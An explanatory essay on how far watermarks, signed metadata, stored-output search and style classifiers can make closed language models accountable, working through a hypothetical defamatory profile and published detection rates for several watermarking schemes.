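# Accountability for proprietary language models: what provenance and attribution can and cannot guarantee

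## What does it mean to be accountable for a closed language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Most of the strongest models are closed, or proprietary, meaning that the company that built the model keeps it on its own computers, and everyone else sends it text and receives text back through a website or programming interface. In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024) define such services largely by what the customer does not get: the architecture, the training procedure, the training data, and any means of inspecting or changing the model's internal states. People who download an open model, by contrast, can run it on their own hardware and inspect its internal states.

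Readers often cannot tell a model's text from a person's. One response is to make the text traceable, so that people can later find out which model wrote it, at whose request and from what material. Researchers and policymakers often present this as a way to achieve accountability. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tracing methods, refers to "verifiable chains of accountability" throughout a model's life. Whether tracing can provide this depends on what accountability means and which kind of trace is available.

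A made-up case helps distinguish the parties. A company runs a news site about the building trade. One of its editors asks a closed model for a short profile of a contractor, Anna Reyes, and the model falsely writes that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The site publishes the profile and Reyes loses a contract. The provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it. The company behind the news site is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product. The editor is the user, and Reyes is the person affected. She has no account with the provider, never agreed to its terms, and may not know that a model wrote the false sentence.

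### An actor and a forum

The word accountability comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses this history to show how much the word's meaning has changed. The people in power now give the account, and others examine it. Proposals to trace AI text can return to the older sense by treating a complete record as sufficient for accountability.

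Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body, or a single person such as a journalist. Bovens wrote about European institutions, but the definition applies easily to closed language models.

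The actor owes the explanation to somebody in particular and is not free to give whatever account it likes, so a provider's blog post about its safety work does not count. The consequences may be a fine or damages, or something informal such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone, but parliament may act on the ombudsman's findings. Bovens insists only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information.

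Reyes could turn to a court that hears claims for damage to reputation, a press council, and perhaps a data-protection authority. These forums would want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The court would ask whether the publication was unlawful, while the press council would ask whether the editor had checked the claim.

Under this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen's list of the work accountability requires: establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility, setting standards and applying them to the conduct and to the reasons given for it, and building the capacity to sanction. A perfect trace of the sentence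 about Reyes would help to establish the facts, but it would not supply a standard of care for publishers or a court with power over the provider.

The actor can also be hard to identify. Many people contribute to what an organisation does, and an outsider can seldom work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The law usually holds the organisation itself to account and leaves its managers to decide which individuals were responsible. That helps Reyes up to a point, since she can complain about the news company without knowing which editor typed the request. But this remedy only works within one organisation, and the publisher and the provider are separate companies that can each blame the other.

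### Traceability in the trustworthy-AI frameworks

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists transparency and accountability as two of its seven requirements. It places traceability under transparency, as a mechanism that "can help". The accountability requirement calls for auditability and accessible redress, a way for a harmed person to obtain a remedy.

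The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles many governments have adopted, ties accountability more closely to traceability. Under its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, organisations should be accountable for the proper functioning of their AI systems, and "to this end" they should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and get answers when they inquire. The OECD also distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility. Liability refers to adverse legal implications, while responsibility can mean only a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability is the expectation that an organisation will make its system work properly and be able to show how it did so. A trace can establish responsibility in the causal sense. The principle doesn't specify who may inquire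 or what follows from a bad answer, which are the roles Bovens gives to the forum.

The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it. *AI RMF 1.0* states, "Accountability presupposes transparency," and adds that keeping the provenance of training data, and attributing a system's decisions to subsets of that data, can help with both. The same passage tells readers to consider "the need to safeguard proprietary information". For a closed model, that caveat could negate the advice, since the training data are part of what the provider withholds.

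Auditability may offer a way around the conflict. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as the capacity of a system, and of the processes that produced it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance. This requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs (the provider's stored records of use), but the system itself need not be transparent or explainable. An auditor bound to confidentiality could read logs that the public never sees. A forum can therefore examine a model that is closed to its customers, if some law or contract gives the forum access.

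### Spreading accountability along the supply chain

None of these frameworks settles how several companies should divide accountability. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) address that problem in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* by revising a framework they published with two co-authors in 2021. The earlier version centred on the team or company that built an AI application, which they argue made sense while the underlying infrastructure was fairly harmless. Now the application often runs on a frontier model that its owner revises without a published schedule, and even the owner only weakly understands the model's new abilities and limits.

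Their first change is to attach accountability to the supply chain, which runs from the frontier model developer through the application developer to the user. Each party is accountable for its own contribution. Upstream companies supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, which downstream companies rely on by contract. Independent auditors and benchmark designers check the claims at various points. Investors, insurers, trade bodies and governments apply pressure from outside the chain, but they react more slowly and have less direct control.

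The second change is to monitor outcomes continuously after release. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point to the gap described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between how systems perform in controlled tests and how they behave in use. Users, civil society or the companies that build on a model are the first to notice many failures, so the accountability system has to collect their observations.

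The third is to hold users accountable too. Users shape what a model writes through their prompts, and some try to defeat its safeguards. Percy and d'Avila Garcez deny that this shifts blame from developers, and they recognise the danger of making someone responsible without giving them real control. Their example is a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and must step in when one produces a red-flagged answer. They compare finding errors in fluent machine text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo. The editor who skimmed the profile of Reyes had much the same task.

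To show the difference the changes would make, they imagine a security agency that buys a system for finding threats in public communications. The system combines a provider's model, an intermediary's platform and an integrator's software. The agency gradually starts monitoring the whole population, analysts find prompts that reveal people's political affiliations, and some users get around the safeguards. Under the older approach, auditors inside one organisation might see neither the model upstream nor the practices downstream, and problems would emerge late. Under the revised approach, the intermediary could notice the unusual pattern of use, the provider would already have documented the model's limits in inferring sensitive traits, and the integrator could report the departure from the system's intended purpose.

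The case is hypothetical, and nobody has run the scheme. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say it needs credible standard evaluations, information-sharing along the chain, aligned incentives and institutions able to act on the signals. Without these, they warn, the arrangements could become fragmented or performative, or dominant companies could capture them. Reyes would face two further difficulties. The assurances pass through contracts between companies, and she is party to none of them. Every layer downstream also depends on what the provider chooses to disclose. The scheme describes the actors well but is vaguer about the forum that would settle their disputes. American officials have not resolved this either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, reports on a meeting where more than 400 participants discussed how to manage "super intelligence (SI) incidents",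 such as harms from misuse or malfunction. It lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Four links under one word

Provenance is information about where a text came from and what people or systems have done to it. Attribution is a claim that links the text to a particular model, person or source, and it can be wrong. Traceability is the ability to follow the text back to the system, people and data behind it.

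In practice "provenance" stretches over several different facts. The US telecommunications agency, in NTIA's *Standardize and encourage information production*, uses it for information about training data, about whether content is AI-generated, and about whether the content's supposed source is authentic. Pang and colleagues are more systematic. They write the probability that a model produces an output *y* as

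P(*y* | *x*, *E*, *M*ᵢ, *T*, *θ*)

where *x* is the prompt, *E* is any outside material such as retrieved documents, *M*ᵢ is the particular model, *T* is its training data and *θ* stands for the parameters it learned from that data. Their four kinds of sourcing work backwards from *y* to the model, to a component inside the model, to the training data, or to external data, in which they include the user's input.

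The formula has no term for the person who typed *x*. If the editor and a stranger send the same prompt to the same system, the probabilities are the same, and unless the provider marks each customer's text, nobody can tell from the wording which of them asked. Using the formula also requires knowing *M*ᵢ, but the customer of a closed service may know only a product name. Tracing a text to a component of the network matters much more to engineers who want to repair the model than to a court. For accountability, it is more useful to separate four other links: from the text to the model, from the text to the requester, from the text to its sources, and from the service to the version of the system that was running.

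Closing a model affects each of them differently. An investigator judging whether a certain model wrote the sentence about Reyes would like to calculate how likely that model was to write it, but this generally requires access that the provider does not give. The provider can instead watermark its model's text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words that depends on a secret key. Because the provider holds the key, others may have to rely on its detector.

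The effect is partly the reverse for the requester. A person who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with its developer. A closed service handles every request centrally, and La Malfa and colleagues note that its licence typically lets the company collect and use prompts. A closed service can therefore keep a record of requests, but the provider holds that record and Reyes cannot read it.

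A statement may come from the training data, which the provider keeps secret, or from documents the system looked up while answering, which the service may or may not display. Perhaps an old news report concerned another contractor with the same name. Reyes can guess this but cannot search the data to check.

The system's version is easy to overlook because the product's name may stay the same while the model behind it changes. La Malfa and colleagues describe services that providers update continuously, sometimes replacing older models with little notice. The services' answers to the same question also vary, and users have few settings to control this. If Reyes's lawyer types the editor's prompt three months later and gets a harmless profile, that proves very little. Only the provider can say which model answered the editor and under what instructions.

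### Which links does accountability need?

Reyes may need none of them to hold the publisher accountable. The company put the statement on its own site under its own name, and the statement is false whoever or whatever drafted it. To discipline the editor, the company needs to know who made the request, but its own records may be enough for that. A case against the provider is harder to make, because Reyes would have to show that its model wrote the sentence. A forum would probably want the prompt as well, since an editor who asked for an invented scandal is in a different position from one who asked for a factual profile. To decide whether the provider had been careless, the forum might also need to know which version was running and what the provider knew about its errors. The sources would help explain the mistake and prevent another, though a judge could perhaps rule without them.

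The provider holds most of this evidence and is also one of the parties whose conduct is in question. Which of the four links does a forum need to judge that conduct?

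## How can a text be traced to the model that produced it?

If the news company wants the provider to share the blame for the profile of Reyes, the company must first show that the provider's model wrote it. An investigator without access to the model's probabilities can look for a watermark. Anyone who holds the watermark's key can test a finished text for it without running the model.

### How a model chooses a word

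Language models generate text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model.

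Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a remark about cold weather that needs a second adjective. "Sugary" would make no sense, but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and the software uses a random number to choose between them. The reader never sees that number and has no reason to care about it.

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at such a point. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Customers who use a model through its programming interface can often change the entropy with the "temperature" setting. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

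To watermark text, the provider replaces the random number normally used to draw each token with the output of a pseudorandom function, which calculates a number from a secret key and the last few tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recalculate them from the finished text and check whether the tokens follow them more closely than chance would explain. The model needs no retraining because watermarking changes only how tokens are drawn.

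### Green lists and a count

The easiest scheme to follow comes from the University of Maryland, where Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed it with proprietary models in mind. For every new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It puts the preceding token through a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
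2. It uses that number to sort the whole vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and draws a token as usual.

The lists change from one position to the next, so "solid" may be green after "a" and red after "very". No word becomes noticeably more common to a reader in the model's writing overall.

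In a simpler version of the scheme, the software never uses a red token. That makes detection easy but damages the text, because "Obama" might be on the red list right after "Barack". Adding δ does less damage because it changes the probabilities a lot when several words are plausible but only slightly when one word is nearly certain. With δ = 2, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. A word that the model gives a 99% chance still has at least a 93% chance when it is on the red list.

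To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the hash function and the text, but neither the prompt nor the model. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text contains than an unmarked text would on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count in unmarked text typically varies by chance.

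Suppose the profile of Reyes has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step, so T = 200 and γ = 0.5. A writer unaware of the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, the surplus is 30 and z is about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which a 200-token text passes with 129 green tokens. Their marked passages of that length averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z of about 8.4.

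The one-in-100,000 figure relies on two simplifications. First, the z-test treats the count of green tokens as if it followed a bell curve. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that people typically use this approximation for large samples. It is close enough for 130 green tokens in 200, where the exact coin-tossing calculation gives about one in 75,000. Second, the test treats every token as independent evidence. If "Reyes" happens to be green after "Anna", each repetition of her name adds another green token, even in a profile that a person wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

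The formula also limits what the test can show about Reyes's complaint. When every token is green and γ is 0.5, z equals √T, so a passage of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach 4. The sentence saying that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019 has roughly a dozen tokens. The test could connect the whole profile to the model, but it couldn't rule out that the editor wrote that sentence.

### Changing only the source of randomness

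Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on watermarking during a two-year leave at OpenAI. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave in November 2022, describes a watermarking scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only how the software draws from them.

Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token *i*, a pseudorandom function takes the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If pᵢ is the model's probability for that token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

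rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the function returns 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey". The resulting scores are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the software writes "grey". If the preceding words were different, the function would return different numbers. Over many different sets of preceding words, the software writes "overcast" 60% of the time, which matches the model's probability.

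This rule reproduces the probabilities exactly. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. When rᵢ is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first is its share of the total rate. Since the pᵢ add up to one, that share is pᵢ.

The winning tokens nevertheless tend to have values of *r* close to 1, so the detector recalculates *r* for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text. In marked text, a choice between two equally likely tokens raises that average to 1.5, but a token that was certain anyway still contributes 1 on average.

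Aaronson proved how much text a detector needs. If *h* is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error, the number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1/h²) × log(1/α)

Reducing the chance of error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 only doubles the length of text needed to detect the watermark, whereas halving the entropy per token quadruples it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported in the lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

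OpenAI did not release the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson recalled that one of the company's worries was that customers would dislike watermarking and go to a competitor. A year later, OpenAI announced a text watermark in response to European rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, put the watermark's detection rate at about 80% for 200-token passages.

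### A tournament among candidate words

Google was the first to put such a watermark into a product that millions of people use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key. It uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random. The winners go on to the next round, which uses a new set of scores, and the final winner becomes the next token.

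Suppose the profile so far reads "Reyes has a" and the tournament has three rounds, which requires eight candidates. The draw produces "solid" four times, and "good" and "strong" twice each. In the first round, "good" scores 0 and loses its matches to "solid", while "strong" and "solid" both score 1 and "strong" wins a coin toss to advance. In the second and third rounds, "strong" scores 1 and "solid" scores 0, so "strong" wins the tournament even though the model gave "solid" twice the probability. The scores depend on the preceding words, and over many contexts "solid" would win as often as the model's probabilities imply.

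Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments, which in theory would require over a billion candidates for each token. According to Google's developer documentation, *SynthID*, the software adjusts the model's logits instead of drawing all the candidates. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time needed to generate a token.

A detector with the key looks up the scores of the tokens that actually appear and averages them across all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For marked text, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, derive an average of

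(3 − C) / 4

for each match, where *C* is the probability that the two competitors are the same token. The reasoning is short. If they are the same, the match has no effect and the winner's expected score is 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both have 0, which gives 3/4. Weighting the two cases by *C* and 1 − *C* produces the formula. With two equally likely words, *C* is 0.5 and the first-round average is 0.625. When only one word is possible, *C* is 1 and the average falls back to 0.5. Later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones because the surviving candidates grow more alike.

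Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, and traces the whole family of methods back to Aaronson's proposal.

### Does the watermark change the writing?

The green-list scheme alters the model's token probabilities, so raising δ strengthens the mark but eventually worsens the text. Aaronson's scheme and the standard form of SynthID-Text avoid this tradeoff. Dathathri and colleagues call such schemes non-distortionary. The weakest form of this property applies to a single token and requires that, averaged over all the random numbers the key might produce, each token appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply.

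Keeping a watermark from changing the model's probabilities is harder for a whole response than for a single token. If the same four tokens occur twice in one response, the software gets the same random numbers both times, and the repeated bias can make the text repeat itself. SynthID-Text deals with this by leaving the second occurrence unmarked. The probability of any particular response, averaged over possible keys, is then the same as without the watermark.

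The guarantee then covers a single response, but not a collection of them. Someone who asks the marked model the same question many times will get answers that are more alike than the unmarked model's. In the plain form of Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding text determine every token, so the same prompt produces the same answer. Aaronson suggested in the AXRP interview that a provider could add some true randomness, which would weaken the mark. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two competitors in each match, which strengthens the mark but lowers quality somewhat.

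Google tested the non-distortionary setting on real users before adopting it. It sent a random fraction of queries to its chatbot, Gemini, to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

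Random assignment and the size of the sample make this good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but it is weaker evidence that the watermark doesn't affect quality. The rates include only people who clicked, and each person judged an answer without seeing the alternative. A reader may also approve of an answer that contains an error, and an average over every kind of chat could hide a problem in one kind, such as poetry. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment on Gemini's traffic. Partly for that reason, Dathathri and colleagues ran a smaller study with an openly available model and published the data. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

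The two studies show that a provider can mark text without annoying its customers. Neither was about accountability, and they don't show whether someone can later find the mark in an article that has been copied and edited.

### Text with little room for a mark

None of the three schemes provides evidence where the model has no real choice about what to write. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code that loops through a list to add up its numbers. After the first few characters, a competent programmer and a language model would write the same thing. A watermark that forced a different token into the line could break the program. Comments inside the code leave more freedom, as Anthropic points out, because the computer ignores them.

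Watermarking is also difficult when a model states plain facts, because it has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". When a model proofreads a draft, nearly all the words come from the person who wrote it, so only the few corrections can carry a watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues put numbers on this with a quantity they call spike entropy. For token probabilities pₖ it is

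S = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ)

where *c* is a constant that depends on γ and δ. *S* is smallest when one token has all the probability and largest when the tokens are equally likely. They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least a fixed multiple of *S* times the length of the text. For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, that minimum runs from 100, which is what an unmarked text would contain, to about 176. Their news-like test passages had an average *S* of 0.807, which guarantees about 142. Most of the passages the detector missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reciting text it had memorised.

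Entropy depends on how certain the model is, not on whether it is right. A model that invents a conviction may give similar probabilities to several years and offences, so a false statement could carry more of the watermark than a true one. That would help Reyes a little, though the statement about her is still too short to test on its own.

Watermarks may be weaker in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Deployers can also reduce it by lowering the temperature, so a publisher that prefers predictable output could weaken the evidence of a text's origin without meaning to. Anthropic warns that text from several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes the temperature or similar settings from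 their defaults.

### Tracing text without a watermark

A provider can instead attach the information to a file. Content Credentials are signed metadata that follow C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. When Claude produces an image file of a supported type, Anthropic's system adds metadata recording that Claude made or processed it. Any compatible program can check the cryptographic signature to see who issued the metadata, without needing statistics, a minimum length or a secret key.

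The note is stored in the file rather than in the words, so the editor who copies a profile from a chat window into the news site's publishing system leaves any metadata behind. Even for images, OpenAI warns that people can strip the metadata and that uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy it. A watermark lasts better because it can stay in copied text, as Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reports.

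The provider can also keep every response and search them when someone asks where a text came from. For the sentence about Reyes, this might work better than any watermark. A dozen words are too few for the statistical test, but her name, the offence and the year together make a distinctive phrase to search for. The matching record could also include the editor's prompt, which would show whether the editor had pasted in a finished accusation and asked the model only to tidy it.

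Aaronson raised two objections to relying on a database of a model's outputs. First, a service that tells anyone whether a given text is in the database could reveal what other people have been using the model for. Websites avoid storing original passwords by comparing scrambled versions, but that method works only on exact copies. An investigator usually has an excerpt or an edited version, and searching for shared snippets compromises privacy further. Second, a match does not always show that the text came from the model. A model may well have written out the first hundred prime numbers for someone, but many people have also done so without its help. Aaronson still thought that a database might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement. Dathathri and colleagues add that such a database requires storing every interaction and, to cover more than one company's models, coordination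 between providers.

Style classifiers work without the provider's cooperation. A developer collects texts by people and by models, trains a program to tell them apart, and applies it to new text. The program detects habits of phrasing. For example, Anthropic mentions that models often use the word "quietly" and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. A classifier can flag unwatermarked output, including text from a model that someone runs at home.

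Classifiers identify machine-written text by its resemblance to other machine-written text, so they can mistake human writing for a model's. Dathathri and colleagues report that classifiers perform inconsistently, do badly on kinds of text absent from their training data, and may wrongly flag certain groups more often, such as non-native speakers. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson recalled that early tools attributed passages of Shakespeare and the American Declaration of Independence to a machine. Detection also becomes harder as models improve, because language models are largely trained to write what a person would have written.

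OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 and admitted at the time that it caught only 26% of AI-written text in its tests while wrongly flagging 9% of human writing. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. Classifiers have improved since, but they still rely on how a text reads, so an accused writer has difficulty rebutting the result. The error rate of a watermark test can at least be calculated in advance.

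The methods can work together. A publisher might use a classifier to pick out a suspicious article, ask the provider to test it for a watermark, and seek the stored record only if the case is serious. The watermark test and the stored record both depend on the provider.

| Method | What it needs from the provider | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Software that marks the text as the model writes, and either the key or access to a detector | The provider's model probably chose many of the words, if the passage is long enough and had enough room for choice |
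| Content Credentials | A signed note in each file | The provider's system made or processed the file, if the note is still attached |
| Matching against stored outputs | A record of all responses, and a search of it | The model produced the same or nearly the same words for a customer |
| Style classifier | Nothing beyond samples of the model's writing | The text resembles machine writing, which is weak evidence about which model wrote it |

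## What does finding, or not finding, a watermark show?

Suppose the provider agrees to run its detector on the profile of Reyes. The detector might report a watermark in text that the provider's model had no part in, which is a false positive, or miss a watermark, which is a false negative. Researchers usually describe a detector by its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it flags, and its detection rate, the share of marked texts it finds. The provider can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false positives, but the detector will then miss more watermarks.

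### OpenAI's figures for textGrain

The watermark OpenAI announced in October 2026, textGrain, gives the key less control over each token than Aaronson's scheme does. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Suppose the next word in a remark about the weather is equally likely to be "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but any single key produces a bias that a detector can measure. The choice of word is still partly random, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI limits how much randomness the watermark may use up, and calls this limit an entropy budget.

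OpenAI set its detector to a target false-positive rate of 1%. In text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rijo quotes the company as saying rates were "substantially lower" in mathematics, where a writer has less freedom to choose words.

Editing the text reduced detection more than shortening it did. 樊 reports that in a test on 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were replaced.

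These are the company's own results, and psychology is a favourable subject because it leaves the model many choices of wording. A profile of a building contractor contains names, dates and places, which the model mostly has to copy. If the profile of Reyes has 200 tokens, the chance of finding a textGrain watermark in it is probably below 80%, even before the editor changes anything. OpenAI warns that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

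### An experiment on SynthID-Text

Researchers outside the companies cannot turn off the watermark in ChatGPT or Claude to compare outputs with and without it, but they can do this with the open-source version of SynthID-Text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested this version in its non-distortionary setting on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

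Nemecek and colleagues gave each model 500 open-ended prompts and collected three answers to each. The first answer had the watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. The third had neither the watermark nor the same seed. Two ordinary answers from the same model also differ, so the third answer shows how much difference to expect without a watermark. They generated the same three kinds of output for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

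The largest difference that would count as negligible was set before the tests were run. For prose, the limit was a 5% change in either direction in perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The watermark lowered perplexity by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, while changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. A language model also compared pairs of answers, with no indication of which one had the watermark. It rated most pairs as ties, and the overall win rate for the watermarked answers was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

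The results for code were less uniform. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. Changing the seed didn't produce a comparable drop, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so the watermark seems to have slightly lowered Llama's pass rate. The interval also extended slightly beyond the five-point limit, so the experiment did not establish equivalence for Llama's code. The drop doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee for the non-distortionary setting, which holds only on average over all possible keys.

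The quality results are consistent with what the providers say. Google found no difference in user ratings, and OpenAI reported no practically meaningful loss on standard benchmarks when it ran its Astra model with textGrain on. The detection results were much less encouraging. At a 1% false-positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model, and in 59% of Gemma's and 56% of Llama's at 400 tokens.

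For code, the detector scored a randomly chosen watermarked program higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, where guessing would give 50%. For prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. The programs were short as well as predictable, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those pairs apart.

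### Why the two sets of figures can't rank the watermarks

OpenAI's 80% and the 39% don't show that textGrain is twice as good, because almost everything else differed too. OpenAI reported on psychology text from its own technology, while Nemecek and colleagues used answers to general questions from two much smaller models. The model and temperature affect how strong a watermark can be, and the detector also matters. Nemecek and colleagues averaged the raw scores, but Google's software also includes a trained detector that may do better.

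Their threshold was also somewhat uncertain. They set it at the score that only 1% of unwatermarked texts exceed, which they estimated from about 1,000 texts per model (two answers to each of 500 prompts). That score probably depends on the ten or twenty highest-scoring texts, and a different set of prompts could have changed it.

A fair comparison would run both watermarks on the same model and prompts. OpenAI did compare textGrain with other methods, including SynthID for text. Rijo reports the company's conclusion that textGrain "matched or exceeded" them, but OpenAI's documents give no figures. The French company Mistral reached a different ranking in December 2026. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91–95% for Mistral's own watermark on 256-token texts at a false-positive target of 0.1%, ahead of both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral compared the methods at settings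 that reduced the variety of the answers by similar amounts, which is sensible because a provider can usually strengthen a watermark by accepting less variety. However, each company chose the conditions for its own comparison, and each found that its own watermark did at least as well as the others.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to the profile of Reyes. A forum would want the detection rate for short biographical articles from the model in question, at the threshold the provider used and after ordinary newsroom editing.

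### How editing weakens the signal

A watermark is spread over many words, but changing even a few of them can weaken it, because each token's score also depends on the tokens just before it, as Raschka notes of Claude's watermark. When an editor changes one word, the detector also calculates the wrong scores for the next few words.

Take a scheme in which each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, as in SynthID-Text. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens, scattered at random. The detector can recover the original score for a given position only if all five tokens are intact. The probability of that is

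0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

so about 24% of the signal is left. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, 0.9⁵ or about 59% is left. To make up for the loss of three-quarters of the signal, the text would have to be nearly 18 times as long, because random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

If scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, the surviving signal can be converted into a detection rate. In this illustration, which does not describe textGrain, a test that begins with 92% detection at a 1% false-positive rate would fall to about 45% after a tenth of the tokens changed and to about 7% after a quarter did. OpenAI measured 66% and 17% for textGrain. TextGrain lost less than the illustration would predict, but it still lost most of its ability to detect the mark after a quarter of the tokens changed.

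The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If an editor rewrites one block of 50 tokens in a 200-token profile, the edit damages the watermark only in those tokens and at most the next four. At least 73% of the signal remains, three times as much as if the same number of changes were scattered through the text. The watermark might therefore still be detectable after an editor replaces the opening paragraph, but it might not be if the editor makes style changes throughout.

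A shorter window also helps. If each score depends only on the token and the one before it, as in the green-list scheme described earlier, scattered changes to a quarter of the tokens leave about 56% of the signal. Some designers go further and keep the same list of favoured words throughout, but Nemecek and colleagues note that this makes the pattern easier for an outsider to work out.

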